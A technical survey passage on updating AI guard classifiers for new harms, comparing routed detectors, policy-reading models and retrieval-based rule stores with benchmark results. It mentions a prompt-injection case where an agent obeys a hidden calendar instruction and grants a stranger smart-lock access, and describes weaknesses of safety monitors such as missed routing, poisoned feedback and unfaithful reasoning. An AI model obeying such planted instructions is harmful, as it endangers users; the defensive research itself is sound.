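Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that a standard out-of-distribution detector ignores useful information the system already has, namely its stored data and the other tasks it has learned. For a guard model, using that information would mean comparing a possible fraud message with known examples of other harms as well as with typical fraud. A frozen detector can't learn from harms added later. If a fraud detector was trained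 before anyone collected romance scams, it may label many of them as fraud, which is the wrong category but still gets the messages blocked.

### Where overlapping harms break the theorem

Harmful inputs often belong to more than one category, but Kim and colleagues assume that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks. Mo and colleagues describe an AI agent that opens a calendar entry, finds a hidden instruction in it and gives a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. In their benchmark, GuardZoo, this counts as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

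The task probabilities in the theorem must add up to 1. If a text belongs equally to three tasks, each gets at most a third, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three even if every detector was right. Giving each task a separate yes-or-no probability avoids this, since all three can be close to 1. The developer can keep the theory's out-of-distribution detectors but must drop the step that makes the task probabilities add up to 1.

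A case that fits several harm categories is easier to flag as harmful but harder to label with every category that applies. If each of three detectors catches the smart-lock case 90% of the time, with independent errors, at least one catches it 99.9% of the time, but all three do so only 72.9% of the time.

Safe text does not fit the theorem either, because it belongs to none of the harm tasks. A developer can treat "safe" as its own task, although safe texts have no content in common, or expect every detector to reject safe text. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to no learned task, which is closer to how a set of harm detectors is used.

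### RouteGuard

Mo and colleagues tested separate detectors on current guard models in May 2026. Their system, RouteGuard, uses a router to select which detectors to run on a conversation. They trained and tested it on the 15 harm categories in the GuardZoo benchmark. The items are split almost evenly between safe and unsafe, and range from single prompts to records of AI agents using tools.

RouteGuard has five detectors, each covering a group of harms:

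| Detector | Categories |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattack; copyright; sensitive information |
| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crisis; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate and harassment; controversial topics; misinformation; sexual content |

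The published assignment covers 14 categories and omits the fifteenth, terrorism and organised crime. If no detector covers it, RouteGuard can never give that label.

Each detector is a copy of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to name the violations in its own group or answer "none". Its training data includes violations from the other groups, for which the right answer is also "none". The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It lists the groups that seem relevant, such as agent and cyber, or returns an empty set if the conversation looks safe. The system then runs the detectors for those groups and combines the categories they name. If the set is empty, it labels the conversation safe without running any detector.

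The router limits false positives. If it sends 4% of safe conversations to the detectors, the system can't flag more than 4% of them, however many detectors there are. But the router also limits recall. If 90% of self-harm messages reach the right detector and it catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, unless another detector flags some of the rest. If an update to the router lowers the 90% to 70%, the system catches 66.5%, even though the self-harm detector hasn't changed.

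Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single Qwen3Guard models fine-tuned on all the categories together. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, calculated on unsafe items only. The table lists the size of each single model and, for RouteGuard, the size of the router.

| Size | Safe/unsafe accuracy: single model | Safe/unsafe accuracy: RouteGuard | Macro F1: single model | Macro F1: RouteGuard |
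|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 87.41% | 86.28% | 62.65 | 67.76 |
| 4B | 89.17% | 89.21% | 69.93 | 70.24 |
| 8B | 88.99% | 89.19% | 70.54 | 70.99 |

At 8 billion parameters, the gain in macro F1 is only 0.45 points, which Mo and colleagues call modest. A seven-point rise in one rare category would be enough to produce it, and GuardZoo has only 70 items whose sole label is child abuse. The gain in accuracy means that the model classifies about ten more of the roughly 5,160 test items correctly.

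RouteGuard made its five-point gain at the smallest size with six models, which have 3.6 billion parameters in total. A single model with 4 billion parameters did better on both measures. The smallest RouteGuard was also worse than the smallest single model at telling safe content from unsafe, which matters more to users than the category label.

Specialising improved detection of some harms much more than others. The small agent-safety detector scored 94.4 on its category, compared with 80.6 for the single model of the same size and 83.1 for the largest single model. Agent safety concerns actions, such as deleting emails without permission, so it probably has less in common with the other harms. For social risks, the largest single model scored 74.2, while a specialised detector of the same size scored 71.8.

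The choice of router mattered more than the split into detectors. Mo and colleagues tried four other routers with the same five detectors, including one that looked up the most similar training conversations. Macro F1 was between 48.6 and 59.0, at least 11 points below RouteGuard with a 4-billion-parameter router. They also tried five detectors that had each learned all the categories. With the smallest router, the best version of that system scored slightly higher than RouteGuard, and specialised detectors scored higher only with a larger router. These results fit the theorem, since good detectors help little if the system can't identify the right one.

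RouteGuard did better on two source datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. With the largest router, its macro F1 was 30.4, compared with 19.2 for the largest single Qwen3Guard. But a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 reached 28.9, and its F1 for detecting unsafe items was 66.1, almost the same as RouteGuard's 66.3. Much of RouteGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard may therefore come from Qwen3Guard's weakness on those two datasets.

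### Adding the five groups in sequence

In the test closest to a real update, Mo and colleagues introduced the groups one at a time, in the order agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. They fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models of all three sizes on each new group. For RouteGuard, they trained a new detector at each stage, froze the earlier ones and updated the router on a 20% sample of the data from all the groups available so far. The single models got worse at identifying categories after the updates, and RouteGuard kept more of its overall performance.

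This comparison changes two things at once. RouteGuard had frozen detectors and rehearsed old examples through its router, while the single models trained only on the new group. By the last stage, a 20% sample of the training data would be about 4,100 items, whereas 500 stored examples prevented much of a single model's forgetting in the hate-speech experiment by Senarath and Purohit. A single Qwen3Guard trained on the same 20% sample might have kept much of its performance, but Mo and colleagues do not report that comparison. They say that the test assumes access to old data and should not count as a rehearsal-free benchmark.

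The router needs those examples because it is also a classifier that learns new classes in stages. If it trained only on the new group, it could start assigning every input to that group and leave the frozen detectors unused. Each router update can therefore worsen detection of any old category, so the developer has to test all of them again.

Running every detector without a router would avoid the problem. Computing is a minor concern at this scale, since the five detectors have 3 billion parameters in total, fewer than either of the larger routers. The main obstacle is that all five detectors would have to share one false-positive budget. Mo and colleagues give no results for RouteGuard without a router, so we don't know how large that obstacle is.

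One extra detector risks far fewer false positives than fourteen do. A company that has a guard model's weights but not its training data could leave the model unchanged and run a small romance-scam detector beside it. If the guard model flags 4% of safe texts and the new detector flags 0.5%, together they flag at most 4.5%, and recall on the old harms stays the same. The company needs checked examples of romance scams and of safe text, but no examples of the old harms. This is probably the safest way to add a single urgent category, though each further detector can add more false positives.

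## Classifiers that read a written policy

Developers have to collect and check examples of a new harm before they can deploy a separate detector for it, whereas a policy-reading model needs only a description. To cover romance scams, for example, the developer adds a clause to the policy that the model receives with every text, and the new category applies from the next text.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard classifies

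OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as two open-weight models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning, and then judges whether the text violates the policy. A policy might require the model to flag messages that build a romance to ask for money, but not questions from people who suspect a scam. The model would then reason about whether a message asks for money and who is writing to whom.

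OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts a classifier that reads a written policy with an ordinary one, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. When the policy changes, an ordinary classifier needs new labels and new training, while gpt-oss-safeguard needs only an edit to the policy text.

The method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. This training teaches the model how to apply a policy, so the policy itself can change later. OpenAI says it can now update its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, the reasoning takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches.

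The written reasoning also doesn't prove that the verdict came from the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't match the supplied policy.

### Training on rules that keep changing

If every training example came with the same policy, a model could ignore the policy and just learn the labels. Developers therefore vary the policy during training, preferably in ways that change an example's correct label.

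The developers told the larger model to invent rules for *YuFeng-XGuard*'s training examples that would either keep or reverse each example's original label, so a harmless text might get a new rule that banned it. The model then judged the text again using only the new rules, which made it less likely to invent a justification for a badly written rule. Another model checked the result, and the developers discarded examples that failed.

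YuFeng-XGuard relies only partly on a written policy. It learned the definitions of its built-in categories during training, and its input gives only their names. When an operator adds a category, the model reads the new definition but judges the old categories from what it learned earlier.

DynaGuard, a guard model from 2025, takes all its rules from the user. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports that DynaGuard's developers trained it on DynaBench, a dataset in which each item comes with its own list of rules. The lists in the test set average 13.8 rules, and the longest has 91. Nandwana and colleagues at the games company Roblox also published a taxonomy-adaptive moderation model in 2025.

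Li and colleagues trained their own policy reader, also called LPG, on about 40,000 records and tried never to repeat a list of rules. For most records they drew between four and ten rules at random, made sure the list included any rule the text violated, and shuffled it. In 30% of cases they mixed in rules from a different dataset, so that a single list would contain several styles of wording.

### What stays fixed when the policy changes

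The case for policy readers is that adding a clause changes no weights, so the model can't forget anything. Call the weights w, the policy P and the text x. The model's verdict is then

verdict = f(w, P, x)

Unlike fine-tuning, adding a clause changes only P and leaves w the same. If the clause causes problems, the developer can delete it and get the old verdicts back, apart from any randomness in the model's answers. A developer who kept the old weights can undo a bad round of fine-tuning just as easily, but with a policy reader the cause is also easy to find, because the two versions differ by only a sentence or two.

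However, a classifier that reads a written policy may change its verdicts even if its weights stay fixed. Unlike a frozen detector, it takes the policy as input along with the message, so adding a clause on romance scams could change its verdict on a message about suicide.

The argument holds in practice only if the model bases its verdict on the policy clauses it is given, and if adding a clause doesn't change its verdicts on unrelated texts. The model also has to be accurate enough to rely on, because a classifier can keep its original accuracy and still be poor.

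### Does the verdict follow the text?

Li and colleagues tested this by taking texts that violated rules in a list and deleting only the violated rules, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard model in the test, switched in 36%.

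It is unclear whether a text counts as a switch if the model had called it safe all along. If it does, a model that rarely flags anything would score well without using the rules. This could explain much of Qwen3-4B's 64%, since its accuracy and F1 on a modified version of DynaBench imply that it caught less than a third of the violations. It can't easily explain the 82%, because with reasoning Qwen3-4B caught about 17% more violations on that test than DynaGuard-8B did, so it had fewer texts already marked safe.

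DynaGuard makes some use of the policy. When Li and colleagues removed every rule, its F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6 because it labelled almost everything safe. It seems to need some rules before it will flag a text, but not necessarily the rule that the text breaks. Some of its apparent mistakes may also be reasonable, because another rule in a list of a dozen may cover the same text even though the annotators didn't mark it as violated.

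A classifier that keeps applying a deleted rule blocks too much. When a developer adds a harm category, the classifier must instead start flagging texts it previously allowed. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a test of this with new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The models had only the written rule to guide them. A second test widened or narrowed existing categories.

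| Model | New rule: recall | New rule: precision | Changed scope: recall | Changed scope: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

These figures are encouraging for a category that exists only as a sentence in the prompt. Even gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught nearly two thirds of the violations, with very few false alarms. YuFeng-XGuard's developers designed both tests and had trained their model on the same kinds of rule change, so its scores are probably inflated. The ordinary Qwen models didn't have this advantage, but when they used reasoning they did slightly better than YuFeng-XGuard on new rules.

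The results were worse in the second test, where about half of the texts that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged were allowed under the revised rules. A model would produce this pattern if it readily flagged more texts when a rule became wider but kept flagging texts that a narrower rule no longer banned. Developers should therefore be more careful with clauses that create exceptions than with clauses that ban something new.

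### The same image under different policies

Image researchers have tested policy-following more directly by changing the policy while keeping the image the same. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,000 items by pairing each of 265 images with seven or eight policies on average. For example, a medical education site might allow a photograph that a family site would block. They determined the correct answers by applying fixed rules to a list of facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting.

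The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of items with the same image and opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly. F1 barely measures whether a model can do this. If half the items are violations, a model that blocks everything has an F1 of 67 out of 100 but a Policy Shift Score of zero.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
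| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The existing guard models almost never changed their answer correctly when the policy changed. The large general models managed it about half the time.

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. They first taught it to answer under many policies, presented in random order. They then trained it on matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, and added this penalty to the usual loss:

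max(0, m − [s(image, blocking policy) − s(image, allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the margin that the developers want between the two scores. The penalty is zero when the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the allowing one. Without the penalty, the same second stage lowered the model's F1 from 72.9 to 59.2.

Half of the benchmark uses policies that PolicyShiftGuard never saw in training, which makes them similar to a new harm category. The model's accuracy was 69.9% on these policies, compared with 86.3% on familiar ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not trained for this benchmark, reached 78.3% on the unseen policies, and human reviewers reached 90%. Special training therefore helped most with the kinds of rules the model had been trained on.

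### Supervised or reinforcement training?

Training a model to read policies changes its weights, and this can damage the general instruction-following ability that policy reading depends on. Piao and colleagues compared supervised and reinforcement training by fine-tuning an image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy and testing it on five. Policy L1 allows everything, and L5 bans even a kiss. The scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others, out of 100.

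| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces overfitting to the training policy. The L1 rows support this, but L1 is an extreme case because every image is safe under it. Supervised training on L1 therefore taught the model to answer "safe" regardless of the policy. Reinforcement learning avoided this mostly because it changed the model very little. Its gain on L1 itself was only 2.5 points, or about three images.

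In the L5 rows, by contrast, supervised training raised the L5 score by 14 points and the average over all five policies from 49.3 to 51.6. Reinforcement learning added less than three points on L5, and the average fell slightly, to 48.6. In these results, supervised training seems dangerous mainly when the same answer is always right.

In a second comparison, both methods used the same training data, from another image guard project. QwenGuard-7B, the supervised model, scored 84.6 on that project's own benchmark but only 32.8 on the five-policy test. It also did badly on general questions about images, and answered one multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety assessment. SafeGuard-VL-RL, the reinforcement-trained model, kept its general abilities, and its score on the five-policy test fell less, to 45.6 from the original model's 48.7 without any safety training.

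Song and colleagues got their best results with supervised training on very short answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 76.9, compared with 64.6 for a version trained to reason and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of the gap already existed after supervised training, before reinforcement learning began, so the result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than about the effect of reinforcement learning.

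Reasoning raised the general model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Training on examples in which the policy reverses the answer seems to matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

### Does a new clause leave the other verdicts alone?

Adding a clause anywhere but the end of a policy shifts the clauses that follow it. This shift should not affect the classifier's verdict. Li and colleagues tested this by reordering the clauses without changing their content.

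| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Items with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points and fell behind the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which was half its size. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that explains its verdicts, became more accurate even though about a third of its verdicts depended on the order. Overall accuracy can therefore hide many changed verdicts, as it can after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also cite the high standard deviations of the consistency rates as a sign of instability, but any yes-or-no measure with the same averages would have the same standard deviations.

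Varied training seems to help. To modify DynaBench, Li and colleagues shuffled half of the rule lists and deleted the violated rules from some of the others. The smaller DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the modified one, while LPG's fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. LPG's developers designed the modified test around the weaknesses they had trained LPG to avoid. Even so, DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on it, almost the same as LPG.

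Long policies cause a separate difficulty. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the smaller one scored 43.6%, and the general model from which OpenAI built the larger one scored 32.5%.

The 46.3% score counts a result as correct only if the model is right on every policy, so its accuracy on each policy is higher. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten, with independent errors, the model would have been right about 92.6% of the time on each. An eleventh policy of the same difficulty would lower the score to 42.9% even if it left every earlier verdict unchanged. The score therefore can't show whether the policies interfered with each other. To find out, OpenAI would have to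 compare it with results from testing the same policies one at a time.

*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a policy-reading model from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closer to testing added clauses. Its benchmark has 2,000 items that come with both old and newly written rules, divided equally among four cases:

- The text was unsafe under the old policy, and a new rule still bans it.
- The text was unsafe, but no rule in the new list covers it.
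- The text was safe, and a new rule bans it.
- The text was safe, and the new rules have nothing to do with it.

In the last case, the new clauses should not change the verdict. SingGuard's accuracy over the whole set was 74.2% when it reasoned through the rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. Because these are averages over all four cases, they don't show how often an irrelevant clause changed a verdict.

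A direct test would add one clause at a time to a policy that otherwise stays the same. The developer would collect texts that the new clause doesn't concern, classify them with and without the clause, and count the verdicts that change. Verdicts can also vary between runs of the same policy, so the developer should run the old policy twice to measure that variation. Neither the shuffling test nor SingGuard's benchmark follows this design.

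Any operator could run such a test, since it needs no training. But showing that recall hasn't dropped in any old category takes as many harmful items as it does after fine-tuning. The developer has to test again after adding each clause to the policy, although the same items can be reused.

The operator can avoid interference altogether by giving the model one clause at a time. The verdict on the self-harm clause then can't depend on the romance-scam clause, because the model never processes them together. *SingGuard* describes a version that checks the rules in parallel and processes the text only once, which saves computation. But clauses checked separately have to share one false-positive budget, as separate detectors do. The model also can't use an exception in one clause to settle a question raised by another, so each clause has to include its own exceptions.

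### How accurate is a policy reader?

The strongest evidence for fixed classifiers comes from Iris Content Guard, which receives no policy when it runs. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with several policy-reading classifiers and general models, giving them all Iris's policy in their prompts. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests. Qwen3.8-27B was second in the main comparison, catching 66.1%, one request more than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

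The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure, on user requests | Iris | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at 5% false positives, main comparison | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Caught at 5% false positives, including lower reasoning effort | 78.6% | 70.6% |
| Caught at 10% false positives | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| F1 with each model's normal verdicts | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Iris leads at the 5% limit partly because it learned to produce graded scores, which make its threshold much more useful. A reasoning model has usually reached a verdict before writing it, so the probability of "unsafe" is close to 0 or 1, and raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the false ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large general model, almost matched Iris on F1 but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit.

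Other guard models also have unreliable scores. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on unfamiliar kinds of input, including texts with a written policy attached. On at least one kind, every model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. The old threshold may therefore give a different false-positive rate after an operator adds clauses to a policy.

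Ovalle and colleagues ran the comparison on their own benchmark and policy, and Iris had learned that policy from tens of thousands of labelled examples. They also tested the models on public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with the policy. Iris's average F1 on requests there was 94.1, about the same as the best general models and ahead of both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard (86.2 and 88.6). In the main test, Iris's lead was larger on responses than on requests. It caught 93.2% at the 5% limit, compared with 65.7% for the next best model.

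The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also needed about three times as much computing per item as the fixed classifier, and Qwen3.8-27B needed about 14 times as much. Some of that extra computing may be avoidable. Li and colleagues replaced LPG's written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, and LPG ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

OpenAI has an interest in promoting its policy reader, gpt-oss-safeguard, but says that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can still outperform it, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks.

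None of these comparisons covers a harm that is new to both kinds of model. Iris would catch romance scams only if they resembled a harm that it already detects. A policy reader that catches 64% of a new harm is much better than a classifier that hasn't been trained to detect it, but this advantage lasts only until the developer has enough examples to train the classifier.

### From a written clause to a trained detector

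The two approaches work well in sequence. When a new harm appears, the developer can write a clause and have a policy reader apply it immediately. Reviewers check what the reader flags, and their decisions become training data. Once there are enough examples, the developer trains a dedicated detector. No published test has covered all these steps for a single category, but the sequence is consistent with OpenAI's list of cases that suit gpt-oss-safeguard, which includes harms that are still evolving and risks with too few examples to train a classifier.

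But the reader's mistakes can pass into the training data. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are romance scams. A reader with 64% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag 640 scams and 4,995 harmless messages a day. Reviewers would have 10,000 confirmed scams in about 16 days. They would never see the other 360 scams each day, however, and a detector trained only on the confirmed cases would probably miss the same kinds of scam.

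Random checks of unflagged messages would help very little, since only about one in 2,760 would be a scam. It is better to write the clause broadly at first, so that it covers doubtful cases, and narrow it after reviewers have seen what it catches. OpenAI often does something similar when it launches a model, starting with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns about the risks. This approach causes more false alarms in the early weeks. The narrowed clause also needs checking, because models handled that kind of change badly in YuFeng-XGuard's test.

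To save computing, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then examines that content. A new clause has no effect on messages that the small classifiers don't pass on, just as RouteGuard's detectors miss whatever its router doesn't send them. Until the developer trains a small classifier for the new harm, the policy reader has to examine all traffic, or at least much more of it, for the new clause to have its full effect.

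## Stored rules and examples beside a fixed classifier

A policy reader receives the whole policy with every text. A retrieval-based guard model instead keeps a store of rules or labelled examples and looks up the few that most resemble the text. For a message asking an online acquaintance for money, it might find two romance scams and two harmless messages between couples, and give all four to the classifier with the message.

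Rehearsal also uses stored examples, but it uses them in training, to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the classifier reads the examples when it judges a text. If w stands for the weights, M for the store and x for the text, then

verdict = f(w, R(x, M), x)

where R(x, M) is the set of entries that the software retrieves for x. A new entry can change the verdict on x only if it changes that set. This makes an update cheaper to test than a new policy clause, which the model reads with every text. If a developer has 13,000 test items and a new entry changes what the software retrieves for 300 of them, only those 300 need a second run, apart from any randomness in the model's answers.

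### Labelled examples as a library

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta built an early version, *Class-RAG*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge a prompt alongside the two safe and two unsafe examples most similar to it in a library of 7,050. On an unfamiliar dataset, the area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples from that dataset and one other to the library raised it to 0.791 without further training. Some of this gain may come from recognising a text's source, because all the safe items in the unfamiliar dataset were photo captions from a separate collection.

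Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original library to test how strongly the library influenced the verdict. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's own safety training.

A stored example can therefore easily make this classifier block something it used to allow, which is what a new harm category requires. An example meant to stop a false alarm is much less likely to work. The same test shows that a mislabelled example can override a correct "safe" verdict. Chen and colleagues did not retest the classifier on the original dataset after enlarging the library, so they could not have noticed if the new examples had made correct verdicts wrong.

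### How LiSA turns reported mistakes into rules

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, store rules in plain language, which can apply to more cases than a single example. Their classifier is a small general language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5, that decides whether to allow or refuse an action. LiSA updates its store at the end of each day:

1. It collects the mistakes that users reported, with the verdict that each user considers correct.
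2. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turns the day's reports into at most three general rules. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information.
3. The software groups similar past cases. Where a group contains both verdicts, it writes narrower local rules that list the details on which the cases differ. For example, mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture may be acceptable, but not if a fringe group with radical beliefs was involved.
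4. The software merges general rules with similar meanings and adds up the evidence for them.

For each new case, LiSA retrieves up to two local rules and up to two general rules. The classifier receives every retrieved local rule, but it receives a general rule only if enough evidence supports it. If no rule remains, the classifier handles the case as it did before LiSA was added.

To measure the evidence, LiSA counts the reports that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. It treats the rule's true accuracy as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After the reports, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and LiSA takes the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. For a rule with no contradictions, this lower bound is

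0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One confirmation gives 0.05^(1/2), or 0.22, and twenty give 0.05^(1/21), or 0.87. The default threshold is 0.55.

| Confirmations | Contradictions | Share correct so far | Lower bound | Passes 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | Yes |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.80 | Yes |

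The formula is sound, but the counts used in it are questionable. Each new rule starts with counts from all of the day's reports, whatever their subject. If users report six missed romance scams and 20 harmless requests that the classifier refused, a new rule to refuse romance scams would start with six confirmations and 20 contradictions, for a lower bound of about 0.13, although none of those 20 reports involved scams. A rule to allow something could pass the threshold on the same day before being tested on any new case.

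Merging can also count one report several times. Kim and colleagues give an example of a rule with 170 confirmations and 2 contradictions, but their longest test had only 500 cases, and at the average error rate the original classifier would have got about 90 of them wrong.

### Correct reports and reversed ones

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, and after each day tested the system on separate cases from the same benchmark. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test judgments about whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for AI agents. LiSA had the highest score on all three benchmarks with both classifiers. The table shows the final macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse", averaged over the benchmarks for the Gemini classifier.

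| Method | What it stores | All reports correct | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | General rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General and local rules | 0.962 | 0.917 |

General rules helped more than past cases when the reports were correct, but they lost more when some were wrong, because one bad rule can affect many verdicts. The evidence threshold was LiSA's main protection against this. With 20% of the reports reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the threshold and 0.883 with one based only on the share of correct reports. When the reports were correct, the threshold made almost no difference to the average score. Local rules mattered more in that case, since removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

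Local rules lack this protection. One wrong label is enough to make a uniform group of cases look mixed, and the classifier then receives the resulting rule, even if the evidence for it is weak.

Real reports would probably be less helpful than the simulated ones. In the simulation, LiSA received a report for every mistake, and the wrong reports were random. In practice, someone whose harmless request was refused has a reason to complain, but someone who got help running a scam doesn't, so the reports would favour rules that allow more.

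*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) raises a related objection, arguing that guard models with a memory must encounter an attack before they can store it, and that they generalise weakly to its variants. LiSA's gains on separate test cases are some evidence against the second point, though those cases came from the same benchmarks as the reports. The first point stands, since a harm that nobody reports is never stored.

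### When stored entries interfere

A store can grow without getting worse. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories of AI agents in general and found that harmless additions had little effect, but repeated or conflicting entries about the same thing made the agents much less likely to follow a valid update. Sometimes the software failed to retrieve the right entry, and sometimes it retrieved the entry but the model did not act on it. Retrieval limits recall just as RouteGuard's router does.

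Outdated "safe" labels can interfere with a new rule. When a developer expands the self-harm category to include advice on hiding an eating disorder, the store may still hold dozens of similar messages labelled safe. Software that retrieves only the three nearest entries might retrieve only these and miss the new rule. The developer can fix this by correcting or deleting the old entries, without retraining the classifier.

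Stored rules can also make a guard model block too much. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rules describing only what to block raised their guard's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.3% to 13.7%. When they built each rule from a harmful request and a similar harmless one, the rate fell to 3.7%. Even with these paired rules, and although the model's weights never changed, the rate rose on 11 of 12 test streams as the store grew during use. In the worst case, it rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

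Fine-tuning the same model on the same interactions produced a guard that refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests on one benchmark, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for the guard with a store. But the fine-tuned guard also missed fewer harmful requests, so part of the difference may come from a stricter cut-off. The guard with a store also kept learning during the test, while the fine-tuned guard's weights were frozen.

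### PolicyMem

Published in September 2026, PolicyMem avoids one kind of interference by storing each policy as a geometric object instead of text. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, trained a network that turns a policy's description into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space, and turns each prompt and response into a vector z of length 1. The score for policy p is

eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

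where Uₚ contains the policy's eight directions. The score is 1 if z can be built entirely from those directions and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. PolicyMem reads every stored policy for every text, so retrieval cannot miss one. It then bases the verdict on seven summary figures, including the highest score and the average.

Adding a policy doesn't change any old scores, and the order of the policies has no effect. By contrast, when a similar model processed all the policies as one text, reordering them changed its top-ranked policy in 28.3% of unsafe cases.

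Adding policies can still change the verdict. If one of 14 policies scores 0.7 and the others score 0.05, the average is 0.096. Twenty new policies that also score 0.05 lower the average to 0.069, so the part of the model that gives the verdict receives a different input for the same text.

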